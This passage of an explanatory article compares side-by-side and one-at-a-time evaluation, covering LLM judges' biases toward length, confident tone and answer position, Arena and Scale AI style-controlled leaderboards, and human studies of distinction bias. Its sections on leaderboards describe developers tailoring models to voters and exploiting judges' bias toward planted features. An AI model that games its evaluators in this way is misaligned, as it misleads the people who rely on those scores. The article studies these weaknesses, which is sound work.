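Every judge did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones when it compared the options side by side. The decline on misleading pairs was much smaller for the stronger models, at 2 percentage points for GPT-4o compared with 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

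The benefit of comparison on ordinary pairs may be partly due to the response scale. The pointwise judges scored these answers in whole numbers, which often produces ties. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran another test on 358 pairs with no ties in the human verdicts, using finer scores that averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Comparison still did better for all four models, but its advantage with GPT-4o was 3.6 points, compared with 17.1 on MT-Bench.

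The researchers also read the explanations that a judge gave for 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64 of them, it correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose. Going by these explanations, the judge had detected the flaw but gave it too little weight.

Jeong and colleagues proposed a method called PREPAIR to correct this. The judge first writes an analysis of how well each answer follows the instruction, using separate prompts so that it sees only one answer at a time. It then sees both answers with both analyses and picks the better answer.

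In one case, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the answers directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it first analysed the list alone, it noted that the task was to give a single example, and in the final comparison it chose the vacuum cleaner.

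PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved. On ordinary pairs, the results were close to those of direct comparison, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini lost about 3 points.

The improvement seems to come from analysing each answer in isolation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same two analyses with both answers in view, it scored only 37.6% on misleading pairs. The method requires an extra call to the model for each answer, but a developer can store the analysis and reuse it whenever the same answer appears in another pair.

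### Newer judges

The judges in these studies are at least two years old, and some newer ones seem less affected by irrelevant features. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much answer length biased 21 judges when they compared responses to MT-Bench questions. The largest bias was 0.010, roughly a tenth of the effects that researchers reported for models from around 2023.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger effects when answers were padded with filler. Three of five judges favoured the padded version, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and a Claude model preferred the shorter version (−0.12). All five favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off copy of it 88–100% of the time.

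These two results are hard to reconcile because the studies measured bias in different ways. Neither study shows whether the judges would have been less biased when scoring each answer separately. Length is also only one possible distractor feature, so a developer would have to test the particular judge and feature.

### Choosing between two good answers

Tripathi and colleagues found that judges seldom declare a tie even when two answers are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how stable such choices are. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, were given pairs of answers to 29 questions. They compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on its own. The two sets of answers had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

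When the judges compared the same pair of answers repeatedly, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. The rate was around 3% for about half of the questions, but it reached 56% for one reasoning question with one of the judges. Some of this came from random variation in the models' output. With the setting that controls this variation at zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

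Yagubyan concludes that comparison can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The statistical test checked whether one set of answers scored higher across all the questions, so it would find no difference if each set were better on half of them. For a typical question, the two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer, chance would produce a gap of about 0.1. The judges therefore probably did score the two answers to some questions slightly differently, and scores so close to 10 left little room for larger differences.

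A judge that makes the same choice in 97% of comparisons, with the order varying, is responding to some difference that the scores barely show. The study doesn't establish whether that difference is one of substance or style.

### When comparison makes judges more accurate

The clearest evidence that comparison can help comes from a study that used the same response scale for separate and joint evaluation. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight models grade chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, from 1 to 5, on qualities such as fluency and tone. The models saw either one answer or two answers to the same prompt, and graded each one. The researchers inferred from the grades which answer was better, and checked whether this matched the human verdict of a win, loss or tie.

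Agreement with people rose by 10 to 18 percentage points when the models saw both answers. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. The models' grades also came closer to the grades people had given.

In another version, the models saw one answer along with three graded examples. The examples improved the grades, but agreement about which answer was better rose or fell by no more than 3 points. Seeing graded examples was apparently much less useful than seeing another answer to the same prompt.

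However, the people who graded the answers had also seen them in pairs, so some of the gain may come from models and people judging in the same format.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting a known error. The researchers created 403 conversations in which an assistant should or should not use something the user said earlier. In one, a prospective student first insists on a fully online course but later says a hybrid one would be fine. The correct reply recommends hybrid courses too, while the faulty reply still recommends only fully online ones. The researchers tried to match the two replies in style, completeness and general accuracy.

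Five LLM judges evaluated pairs of replies, either by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriately it used the user's history or by comparing the two. The judges gave the correct reply a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in 35.9%. When they compared the replies, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time.

Only 1.1% of pairs had scores in the wrong order, so the scores were very reliable when they differed at all. If a coin had decided every tie, the scores would have been right about 81% of the time, 8 points less often than the comparisons. The figures also show that many of the ties concealed differences the judges could detect. Even if the comparisons were right about every pair that the scores had separated, they must also have been right about at least 69% of the tied pairs:

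$$\frac{89.0 - (63.0 + 1.1)}{35.9} \approx 0.69$$

Side-by-side comparison also produced more wrong verdicts, up to 11% compared with 1.1% for separate scores, so a developer who can discard ties might prefer the scores.

The judges were also poor at identifying what was wrong with a single reply. In a sample of 100 conversations, two graduate students who saw one reply at a time recognised 94% of the replies that neglected a relevant preference, while the best model with published figures recognised 64%. For replies that relied on something irrelevant, the students averaged 56%, and the best of these models reached 70%. Models and people therefore have difficulty with different errors when they have no second reply for comparison.

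### Louder speech

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how whole-number scores can hide a preference. The researchers tested six models that judge speech quality. They changed only the volume of recordings and had the models score single clips, compare two clips, or do both.

All five models that could compare clips favoured the version that was 6 decibels louder, which won between 54% and 62% of the time, counting ties as half a win. One of them, SQ-LLM, preferred the louder clip 59% of the time but gave the two versions the same average score when it scored each one alone. Another, UniSRM, did not change its score for 86% of clips when the researchers added a second of silence at each end. When it compared the two versions, the one with added silence won only 7% of the time.

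Side-by-side comparison revealed preferences about loudness and silence that pointwise scoring had mostly concealed, but neither feature has anything to do with how good the speech is. Developers would want to know about these preferences when checking a judge for bias, but would not want them to decide the result when using the judge to pick the better voice.

Huo and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare some of the clips side by side. People favoured the louder version 61% of the time, so the models were no more biased towards loudness than people were. But when two clips had the same meaning and one used a fuller sentence, the models chose the fuller one 71% of the time and people only 55%. People also tended to prefer neutral speech to happy speech, whereas the models slightly preferred happy speech.

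Comparison does not always increase bias, since some biases were clear only in pointwise scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher scores to single clips with added silence but showed no clear preference for them in comparisons. UniSRM scored angry speech lower than neutral speech but did not favour neutral speech when comparing the two.

### Whether comparison magnifies everything equally

These findings can be reconciled if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to every difference between two answers. Comparison would then help when the answers differ mainly in substance, as in the personalisation test, where the replies had similar styles. It would hurt when they differ only in style, as with the formatting answers that Tripathi and colleagues rewrote. This explanation also fits the results from Jeong and colleagues, in which comparison helped on ordinary pairs and hurt on misleading ones.

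This explanation works for the ties but fails when a good answer is compared with a bad one in an attractive style. Suppose the correct answer is 3 points better in substance and 2 points worse in style, so it leads by 1. If comparison doubles both differences, its lead grows to 2. In the simple model used earlier for the dictionaries, magnifying everything equally can break a tie or widen a gap, but it can never put the wrong answer ahead. That requires comparison to magnify the difference in style more than the difference in substance. If it doubled only the difference in style, for example, the correct answer would trail by 1.

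That is roughly what happened in Tripathi and colleagues' hardest tests. An assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, while the correct answer still scored higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the misleading answer in 64% of comparisons but only about 48% of the time when scoring. Random errors alone would have moved the accuracy of comparisons towards 50%, not well below it.

A better account is that comparison makes judges more sensitive to all differences, but especially to those visible from the two answers alone. A judge can tell which of two answers sounds more confident just by reading them. To tell whether an answer follows an instruction, the judge has to check it against the prompt, and a second answer may distract it from doing so. PREPAIR makes the judge do this check before it sees the other answer, which may be why it helped the weaker models. The same account would explain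 why the lawyers who compared drafts so often chose the longer one.

This account is plausible but not established, and it doesn't explain why Gemini and UniSRM showed some biases only when they scored clips one at a time.

### Robust scores or coarse ones

When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer, pointwise scores flipped in only about 9% of cases. The rate could be this low because the judge ignores style, or because its scale is too coarse to register it. Suppose a confident tone raises a judge's opinion of an answer by 0.3 points. If the judge rounds to a whole number, the score will change for only about three answers in ten. Even then, the losing answer may need another point or two to overtake the winner.

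Several findings suggest that AI judges' scores are too coarse to separate many answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that scores clustered near the top of the scale. Ties were common, and on a 1-to-10 scale, some judges gave an average score between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison.

A finer scale also makes scores agree with comparisons more often. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama 3.1 70B's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of cases, including those where only one method gave a tie. When they had the model use a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, conflicts fell to 14.9%. Rounding therefore probably accounted for about a third of the original conflicts.

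The same question applies to the ties in 85–93% of the formatting pairs. Tripathi and colleagues describe their pointwise score as a probability-weighted average, and two such averages would almost never be exactly equal. The ties presumably come from whole-number scores, in which case rounding could have hidden a small preference for the assertive version.

But the coarseness of the scale cannot fully explain why tone had no noticeable effect on the scores. The scale was fine enough to register broken formatting rules, because the correct answer still scored higher when the faulty one was more assertive. This robustness to tone is useful, at least for rules that a judge can check one by one, even if a finer scale would have shown some effect.

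Pointwise scoring is not always robust. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model scoring its own answers one at a time consistently preferred longer ones, even when they were factually wrong. The researchers switched to pairwise comparison to correct this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), summarising earlier work, reports that pointwise scoring is easier to fool with adversarial answers, but pairwise comparison is more biased towards traits such as length and tone.

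An experiment could separate robustness from coarseness by measuring how large a fault a change in tone can offset in a judge's grades. Researchers would edit the same answers to change their tone and to add real faults of different sizes, such as one, two or three broken rules. Judges would grade the answers on a fine scale, alone and in pairs, as in *MENLO*, so that only the display changed. A paraphrase by the same model that kept the original tone would serve as a control.

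The flip rate would then matter less than how much rule-breaking a confident tone offsets in each mode. If the tone offsets half a broken rule whether the judge sees one answer or both, pointwise scoring is just less sensitive, and averaging many fine-grained scores would reveal the same bias. If it offsets half a broken rule when the judge sees one answer but two broken rules when it sees both, comparison has made the judge worse.

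### Position bias and swapping the order

Comparison also creates position bias, an error that can't occur when an answer appears alone and has no first or second place.

Anand measured the effect of answer order by having four LLM judges compare 12 AI systems with a fixed rival, GPT-4o mini, on the same 24 questions. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons Anand collected. A system that always came first would gain about half of the 8.6 points over its average across the two orders.

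The effect of order varied widely between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so researchers can't rank systems fairly just by always putting them in the first slot against the same rival. In an audit of published papers, Anand found that only 15.9% of those that used LLM judges to compare systems controlled for order.

Despite this bias, the judges agreed far more on how the systems ranked when comparing them than when scoring them. With enough questions, a single judge could reach a reliability of up to 0.986 in comparisons, where 1 is perfect. The limit for scores on a generic scale from 0 to 5 was between 0.60 and 0.79 with a panel of nine judges, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with the six newest. High agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate, because judges that all favour a confident tone will also agree.

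The size and direction of position bias depend on the judge. Huo and colleagues found that when one speech model picked a winner between a shorter and a fuller sentence, it chose the second clip 92% of the time. Other speech models they tested tended to choose the first clip. *Reliability without Validity* reports a position bias of only 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

Swapping the order of two answers changes an AI judge's verdict mostly when the answers are close in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages of text by their relevance to a search query and recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed the verdict. This happened in about 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the model, and more often when the passages were similar in relevance. The models rarely preferred the worse passage in both orders. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons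 responsible for most inconsistency are often those that matter least for ranking systems.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results corrects for any overall advantage of the first or second position. It also shows which verdicts depended on the order. A developer can treat those pairs as ties, but swapping doesn't show which answer is better.

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove the influence of style, because a confident answer sounds confident in either position. Suppose two answers are equally good, the first position adds 4 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, and a confident tone adds 15. The confident answer wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 61% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 65%, which removes the effect of position but leaves all of the effect of tone. Tripathi and colleagues found that about 35%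 of comparisons flipped after they had combined both orders.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* accepts a verdict only if the judge gives it with the answers in both orders, partly because this is meant to filter out preferences based on length or formatting. It does so when the preference is weak enough for position to override it. A judge that reliably prefers the longer answer will choose it in both orders, and its verdict will be accepted.

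## Public leaderboards and models trained on comparisons

Members of the public have made millions of side-by-side judgments of AI answers on the website Arena. The site began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and later operated as LMArena. A high place on its leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have a reason to build models that win comparisons.

On Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes between named models do not affect the ranking. Hiding the names guards against label effects like those Haverals and Martin found with authorship. Visitors can also chat with a single model, but they cannot vote there, so the ranking uses only joint evaluations.

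Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of single-model chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users' votes in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Users may have got used to that company's style or chosen its model because they already liked it. In May 2026, Arena began counting these votes in its scores and correcting for both biases.

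### Adding style to the scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a ranking, with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer. If voters favour long or heavily formatted answers, a model that writes them will get a higher score. The site's operators introduced a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the research group that then ran it. They added differences in style to the formula:

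$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers on a feature such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the estimated influence of that feature on votes. The regression estimates all the scores and influences together. If long answers tend to win, the length term accounts for part of a wordy model's success, so the model's own score falls.

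The operators divided each difference between two answers by the total for both. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length difference is 20/1,020, or 0.02, while for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33. The operators then put all the features on a common scale so that they could compare the coefficients.

In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post from April 2025, the operators repeated the analysis with terms for tone and emoji. These were the coefficients for length and formatting:

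| Feature | August 2024, formatting only | August 2024, length and formatting | April 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, the 2025 figure means that an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time if the two were otherwise evenly matched.

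The first two columns also show how the coefficient for one feature can include the effect of another. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 without a term for length. Adding that term reduced it to 0.031, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The coefficient for length might likewise include the effect of something that nobody measured, such as completeness.

### How far the rankings moved

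The AI company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard inside a chat application. Users occasionally see a reply from the model they are talking to beside a reply from a rival, with both names hidden. They can choose either one or mark both as good or both as bad. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

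Those raw figures could partly reflect better models writing longer replies, so Scale AI also used a regression. It controlled for length, formatting and how long each reply took to load. The table shows the ranks of some models on the two leaderboards, before and after style control:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot Arena, August 2024** | | | | |
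| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| **Scale AI, September 2025** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

GPT-4o mini fell at least as far on difficult questions, from 4th to 11th. But a small change in score can move a model several places on Scale AI's leaderboard, because a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and several models can share a rank.

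How much controlling for a style feature moves a model depends on how the model's style differs from that of its rivals, as well as on the feature's coefficient. Length had the largest coefficient on Chatbot Arena, yet controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it by eight. When the regression has no term for length, the formatting terms also pick up some of the effect of length.

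Scale AI's users preferred replies that took longer to load. The company suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from 2nd to 7th. If the extra reasoning made its replies better as well as slower, this control understated the model's quality.

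The influence of style varies by task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects for answers based on web searches, and made the ranking without style control the default for search. Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

### Padding or thoroughness

Style control does not show that length is irrelevant to quality. Each model has its own score, so the length coefficient depends largely on whether the same model does better with longer answers than with shorter ones. A good model that always writes long answers would not by itself create a length effect, but a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and could also make it better.

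The study of lawyers dealt with this problem by having Claude write weaker drafts that were also longer. Leaderboard operators do not control what the models write. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Until someone runs such trials, the two rankings are best treated as estimates of different things. The uncorrected ranking estimates which model people will choose when they see two answers, while the corrected one estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting. The correction may penalise a model for being thorough.

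Tone is even harder to separate from quality. For the 2025 analysis, the operators had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each model's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. However, one of the operators' examples of a negative reply criticises how the user worded a riddle and then gets the answer wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Voters could have rejected such a reply because of its tone or because of its wrong answer.

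Very negative replies beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this was because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and reward it for doing so. In those conversations, tone is part of what the user asked for. In the regression, the tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, much smaller than the length coefficient, and emoji made almost no difference.

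### Whether the display creates the taste for length

In Arena's side-by-side votes, people favour longer answers, or something that goes with length. The side-by-side display may not be the reason, because people who saw only one answer might favour length just as strongly. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that they would favour it less, because few people know how long a good answer should be, but Arena has no votes from single-model chats to test this.

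Arena already converts single-model chats into comparisons, so it has much of what it needs to test whether showing answers side by side causes the preference for longer ones. It could select two groups of chats at random. Users in the first group would see two answers and rate each, while users in the second would see one answer and rate it on the same scale. If an extra 300 words raised ratings by 0.4 points in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the side-by-side display would account for most of the preference. If the increases were the same, it would mean that people prefer longer answers even without a comparison.

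### Llama 4 Maverick

A model can also be tailored to voters' tastes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, LMArena listed a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. After users raised questions about it, LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of their policy was not what they expected from model providers (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to test the version that people could download, and changed their rules.

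When the operators controlled for style, emoji and tone, the experimental version and Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental version's style therefore probably won it some votes. This doesn't show that its advantage depended on the side-by-side display, since a model designed to please people might also please those who see only one answer.

A company can also raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Arena and selective reporting of the scores. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 15 points above that version's true value.

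The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allow companies to test several versions of a model before release. But if Arena lists a score before the model is released, the company must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. Arena also marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

New votes remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from style. If a company picks the version with the longest and most cheerful answers because voters like them, new voters will probably like them too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also argues that some companies get much more data from Arena than others, which makes it easier for them to tailor models to its voters. Under its current policy, Arena shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve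 those models. Using LLM judges doesn't remove the incentive to tailor models to the judge. Tripathi and colleagues point out that developers can raise a model's ranking by exploiting a judge's bias toward planted features.

Arena has since added other measures of quality. According to its *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it began ranking models by factual accuracy and introduced automatic rankings from reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. These reward models can score new answers without new voters, but unless their designers correct for it, they will also favor longer answers, as voters do. Another leaderboard, launched in June 2026, covers models that carry out tasks and ranks them partly by what users do afterwards, such as downloading a file or trying again. This is closer to separate evaluation because the user is responding to one result.

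### Winning comparisons and earning upvotes

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written answers with those that people reward on public websites. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and used votes to sort the answers to each question into four levels of popularity. For 900 of the questions, they also had four language models write an answer aimed at each level.

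The researchers use "AI preference" to mean what the models changed when they aimed for more popularity, not choices between pairs of answers. One of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers on explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and expression, which covers readability and memorable phrasing.

The models added more reasoning when the target popularity was higher. In DeepSeek's answers to subjective questions, the correlation between reasoning and target popularity was 0.64. In real answers to the same questions, the correlation with actual popularity was −0.08 for reasoning, 0.22 for expression and 0.06 for emotional appeal. All three are weak, and votes also depend on who wrote an answer, when they posted it and how many people saw it.

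Zhang and colleagues then showed 100 university students and graduate students pairs consisting of an AI answer and a real one. The students did not know which was which. They said which answer looked more like the work of a real user and which they would rather like or endorse. The table shows the majority verdicts for three kinds of AI answer, each based on 132 or 134 pairs:

| How the AI answer was written | Looked more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer | Reversal rate |
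|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 6.7% | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| With a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| Revised to cut excessive explanation | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which most students thought one answer looked more human but most preferred the other. This happened in 76 of the 134 pairs that included an answer an AI model wrote directly. The percentages imply that in 74 of those 76, students preferred the AI answer even though the real one looked more human. The students saw both answers when they answered both questions, so this is not a joint-separate reversal. It shows that people don't always prefer the answer that looks more human, though asking both questions on the same page may have influenced the replies.

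The students preferred AI answers that contained a lot of explicit reasoning, while such reasoning earned no extra votes on the websites. Comparison did not necessarily make the reasoning more attractive, because the students also differed from the websites' users, had to choose one answer from each pair, and could not see the author or the number of votes. Nobody posted the AI answers on the websites, and they might have earned plenty of votes there if someone had. The revised answers did slightly better than the direct ones in the comparisons, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

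The websites' votes are also feedback on single answers, because a reader can vote for one answer without choosing between two. Other answers on the page still provide some comparison. These votes went slightly more often to well-phrased answers and no more often to closely reasoned ones. That may be reasonable on a site that people visit partly for entertainment. But a developer who wants to reward sound reasoning would need to do more than replace side-by-side votes with a thumbs-up button, because people can also reward style when they judge one answer at a time.

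## Which verdict to trust when they conflict

The usual argument for joint evaluation is that someone who sees both options, such as both dictionaries, has more information than someone who sees only one. A second option also gives people a reason to question their first reaction. In the hiring experiment, employers who compared two candidates rarely hired the weaker one. Comparison can also make judges more consistent with each other. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which tests ways of judging how well documents match a search query, cites several earlier studies in which people agreed more when they compared two documents than when they graded each one separately.

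Sunstein replies that more information does not guarantee a better judgment. In separate evaluation, people may ignore something important because they cannot evaluate it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly matter once they are using the product. He concludes that neither mode is reliable.

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution illustrates Sunstein's argument with two computers. One displays 1.073 billion colours and runs for six hours on battery, while the other displays 16.7 million colours and runs for eight. Most buyers would probably get more use from the longer battery life, even though the first screen sounds far better. The blogger still prefers to see all the information and decide what matters. That works for a buyer who can ignore an impressive number, but many people can't, judging by the lawyers who chose longer drafts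 and the listeners who chose louder recordings.

Whoever chooses the display can also influence the verdict. According to Sunstein, a seller whose product will appear alone should show buyers a strength they can evaluate, such as an intact cover, and describe its weakness in terms they can't interpret. If the product will appear beside a rival, the seller should make it easy to compare the two on something that sounds important. The seller can also choose a rival that flatters the product, such as a pocket edition that makes a 10,000-entry dictionary look comprehensive.

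Sunstein thinks that global evaluation, which considers the full range of options, would be much better in the right circumstances but is often impractical. It would prevent a seller from choosing which rival product buyers see, though people could still overvalue a feature such as the number of colours. Chatbot answers have a practically endless range of possible alternatives. Sunstein therefore argues that the best mode of evaluation depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off or preventing discrimination.

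### Checking choices against experience

When the goal is to make people happy, researchers can check a choice by asking people how they feel afterwards. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one. Hsee and Zhang expected this error when options differ in degree, such as a larger or smaller salary, but not when they differ in kind, such as an interesting or a tedious job.

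In their first study, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each. Four other groups each saw one figure. These were the average answers, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy):

| Copies sold | All four figures seen together | One figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
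| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier selling 240 copies than selling 80. The difference was 0.7 points between the groups that each saw just one of these two figures. But comparison made the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies look smaller, at 1.7 points instead of 5.0.

Nobody sold a book, so this study cannot show which answers were closer to real feelings. The students who saw all four figures also used nearly the whole scale, so they may have treated the question partly as a request to rank the outcomes.

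A second study, with 360 students, used a real task. Some students read a list of 10 or 25 negative words, such as "hatred", or 10 or 25 positive ones, such as "love", and then rated how they felt. Others compared all four tasks and predicted how they would feel after each. The students making comparisons expected to feel 0.67 points worse after the longer negative list than after the shorter one, and 0.70 points better after the longer positive list. But length made no reliable difference among students who read the words. The students making comparisons were more accurate about the effect of positive versus negative words, predicting a gap of 2.03 points between the two 10-word lists when the actual gap was 2.07.

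Hsee and Zhang also asked students to predict their feelings about just one of the tasks. These predictions resembled the answers of students who did the task, so inexperience alone does not explain why students who compared the tasks mispredicted. Familiarity with the attribute mattered, however. When the researchers repeated the poetry study with a professor's grades from A to D instead of sales figures, the joint and separate answers were almost identical, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts.

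### Chocolate and a bad memory

Another experiment tested whether such errors lead to worse choices. Hsee and Zhang offered students in China two combinations of a task and a reward. They could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose for themselves, and others chose for students who would never hear about the alternative. Two other groups received one of the combinations without choosing. Everyone who did a task rated the experience from −4 to 4.

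| | Failure and large chocolate | Success and small chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it, for themselves or others | 65% | 35% |
| Average happiness of students given it | −0.71 | 2.41 |
| Average happiness of students who chose it | 0.09 | 2.61 |

Most students chose the combination that left people less happy. The students who had no choice provide the better evidence, because those who chose to write about a success may have differed from those who chose to write about a failure.

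The students did not seem to know they were choosing the less pleasant option. When the researchers asked another 33 students which combination would make other people happier, 66% picked the failure and the large chocolate.

It is less clear that the students chose badly because they overvalued the chocolate. Students given the large chocolate enjoyed it no more than others enjoyed the small one, but they ate it while recalling a failure, which may have spoiled it. Students who chose for themselves predicted, on average, that writing about a success would feel 3.13 points better than writing about a failure, and that the large chocolate would feel 1.29 points better than the small one. Added together, these predictions favour the success by 1.84 points, yet most students chose the failure. They may have combined the two parts in some other way, or a minority with much stronger feelings may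 have skewed the averages.

Hsee and Zhang found the same pattern with pictures and noise. People choosing between two combinations preferred a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise to a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise. Among people who experienced only one combination, those who got the baby and the louder noise were happier.

The replication evidence is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two studies with 824 online participants. The poetry result, which concerns imaginary book sales, replicated. In the word study, participants copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the effect of a longer list. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt, so the more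 important experiment on choices still needs a replication.

### Choosing somewhere to live

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) studied Harvard students whom the university randomly assigned to one of 12 residential houses for the next three years. Students learned their assignments near the end of their first year. Before that, they predicted how happy they would be in each house.

Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that students expected living in a desirable or undesirable house to have a large effect on their happiness. A year later, students in the two kinds of house were almost equally happy. Their predictions had depended mainly on location and rooms, which varied a great deal between houses. Yet when asked directly, students said that social life would matter more to their happiness than the building, and it later did.

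According to a second experiment, part of the error came from students' focus on the features that differed most between the houses. Side-by-side comparison could well encourage this focus, but the first study had no group that considered only one house, so it doesn't show how much comparison contributed. Wilson and Gilbert discuss two other causes of such errors. People forget how much other events will occupy their attention, and they underestimate how quickly they will get used to something new. Both could also affect someone who considered only one house.

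A student can also reasonably ignore social life if it is equally good in every house, since it then gives no reason to choose one over another. But it would be a mistake to give up something important, such as the chance to live with close friends, for a better room.

House buyers make similar errors. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with their later satisfaction. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but they overestimated the long-term gain. This study did not vary evaluation mode either, so it supports the claim that buyers mispredict their feelings but does not show that comparison causes the error.

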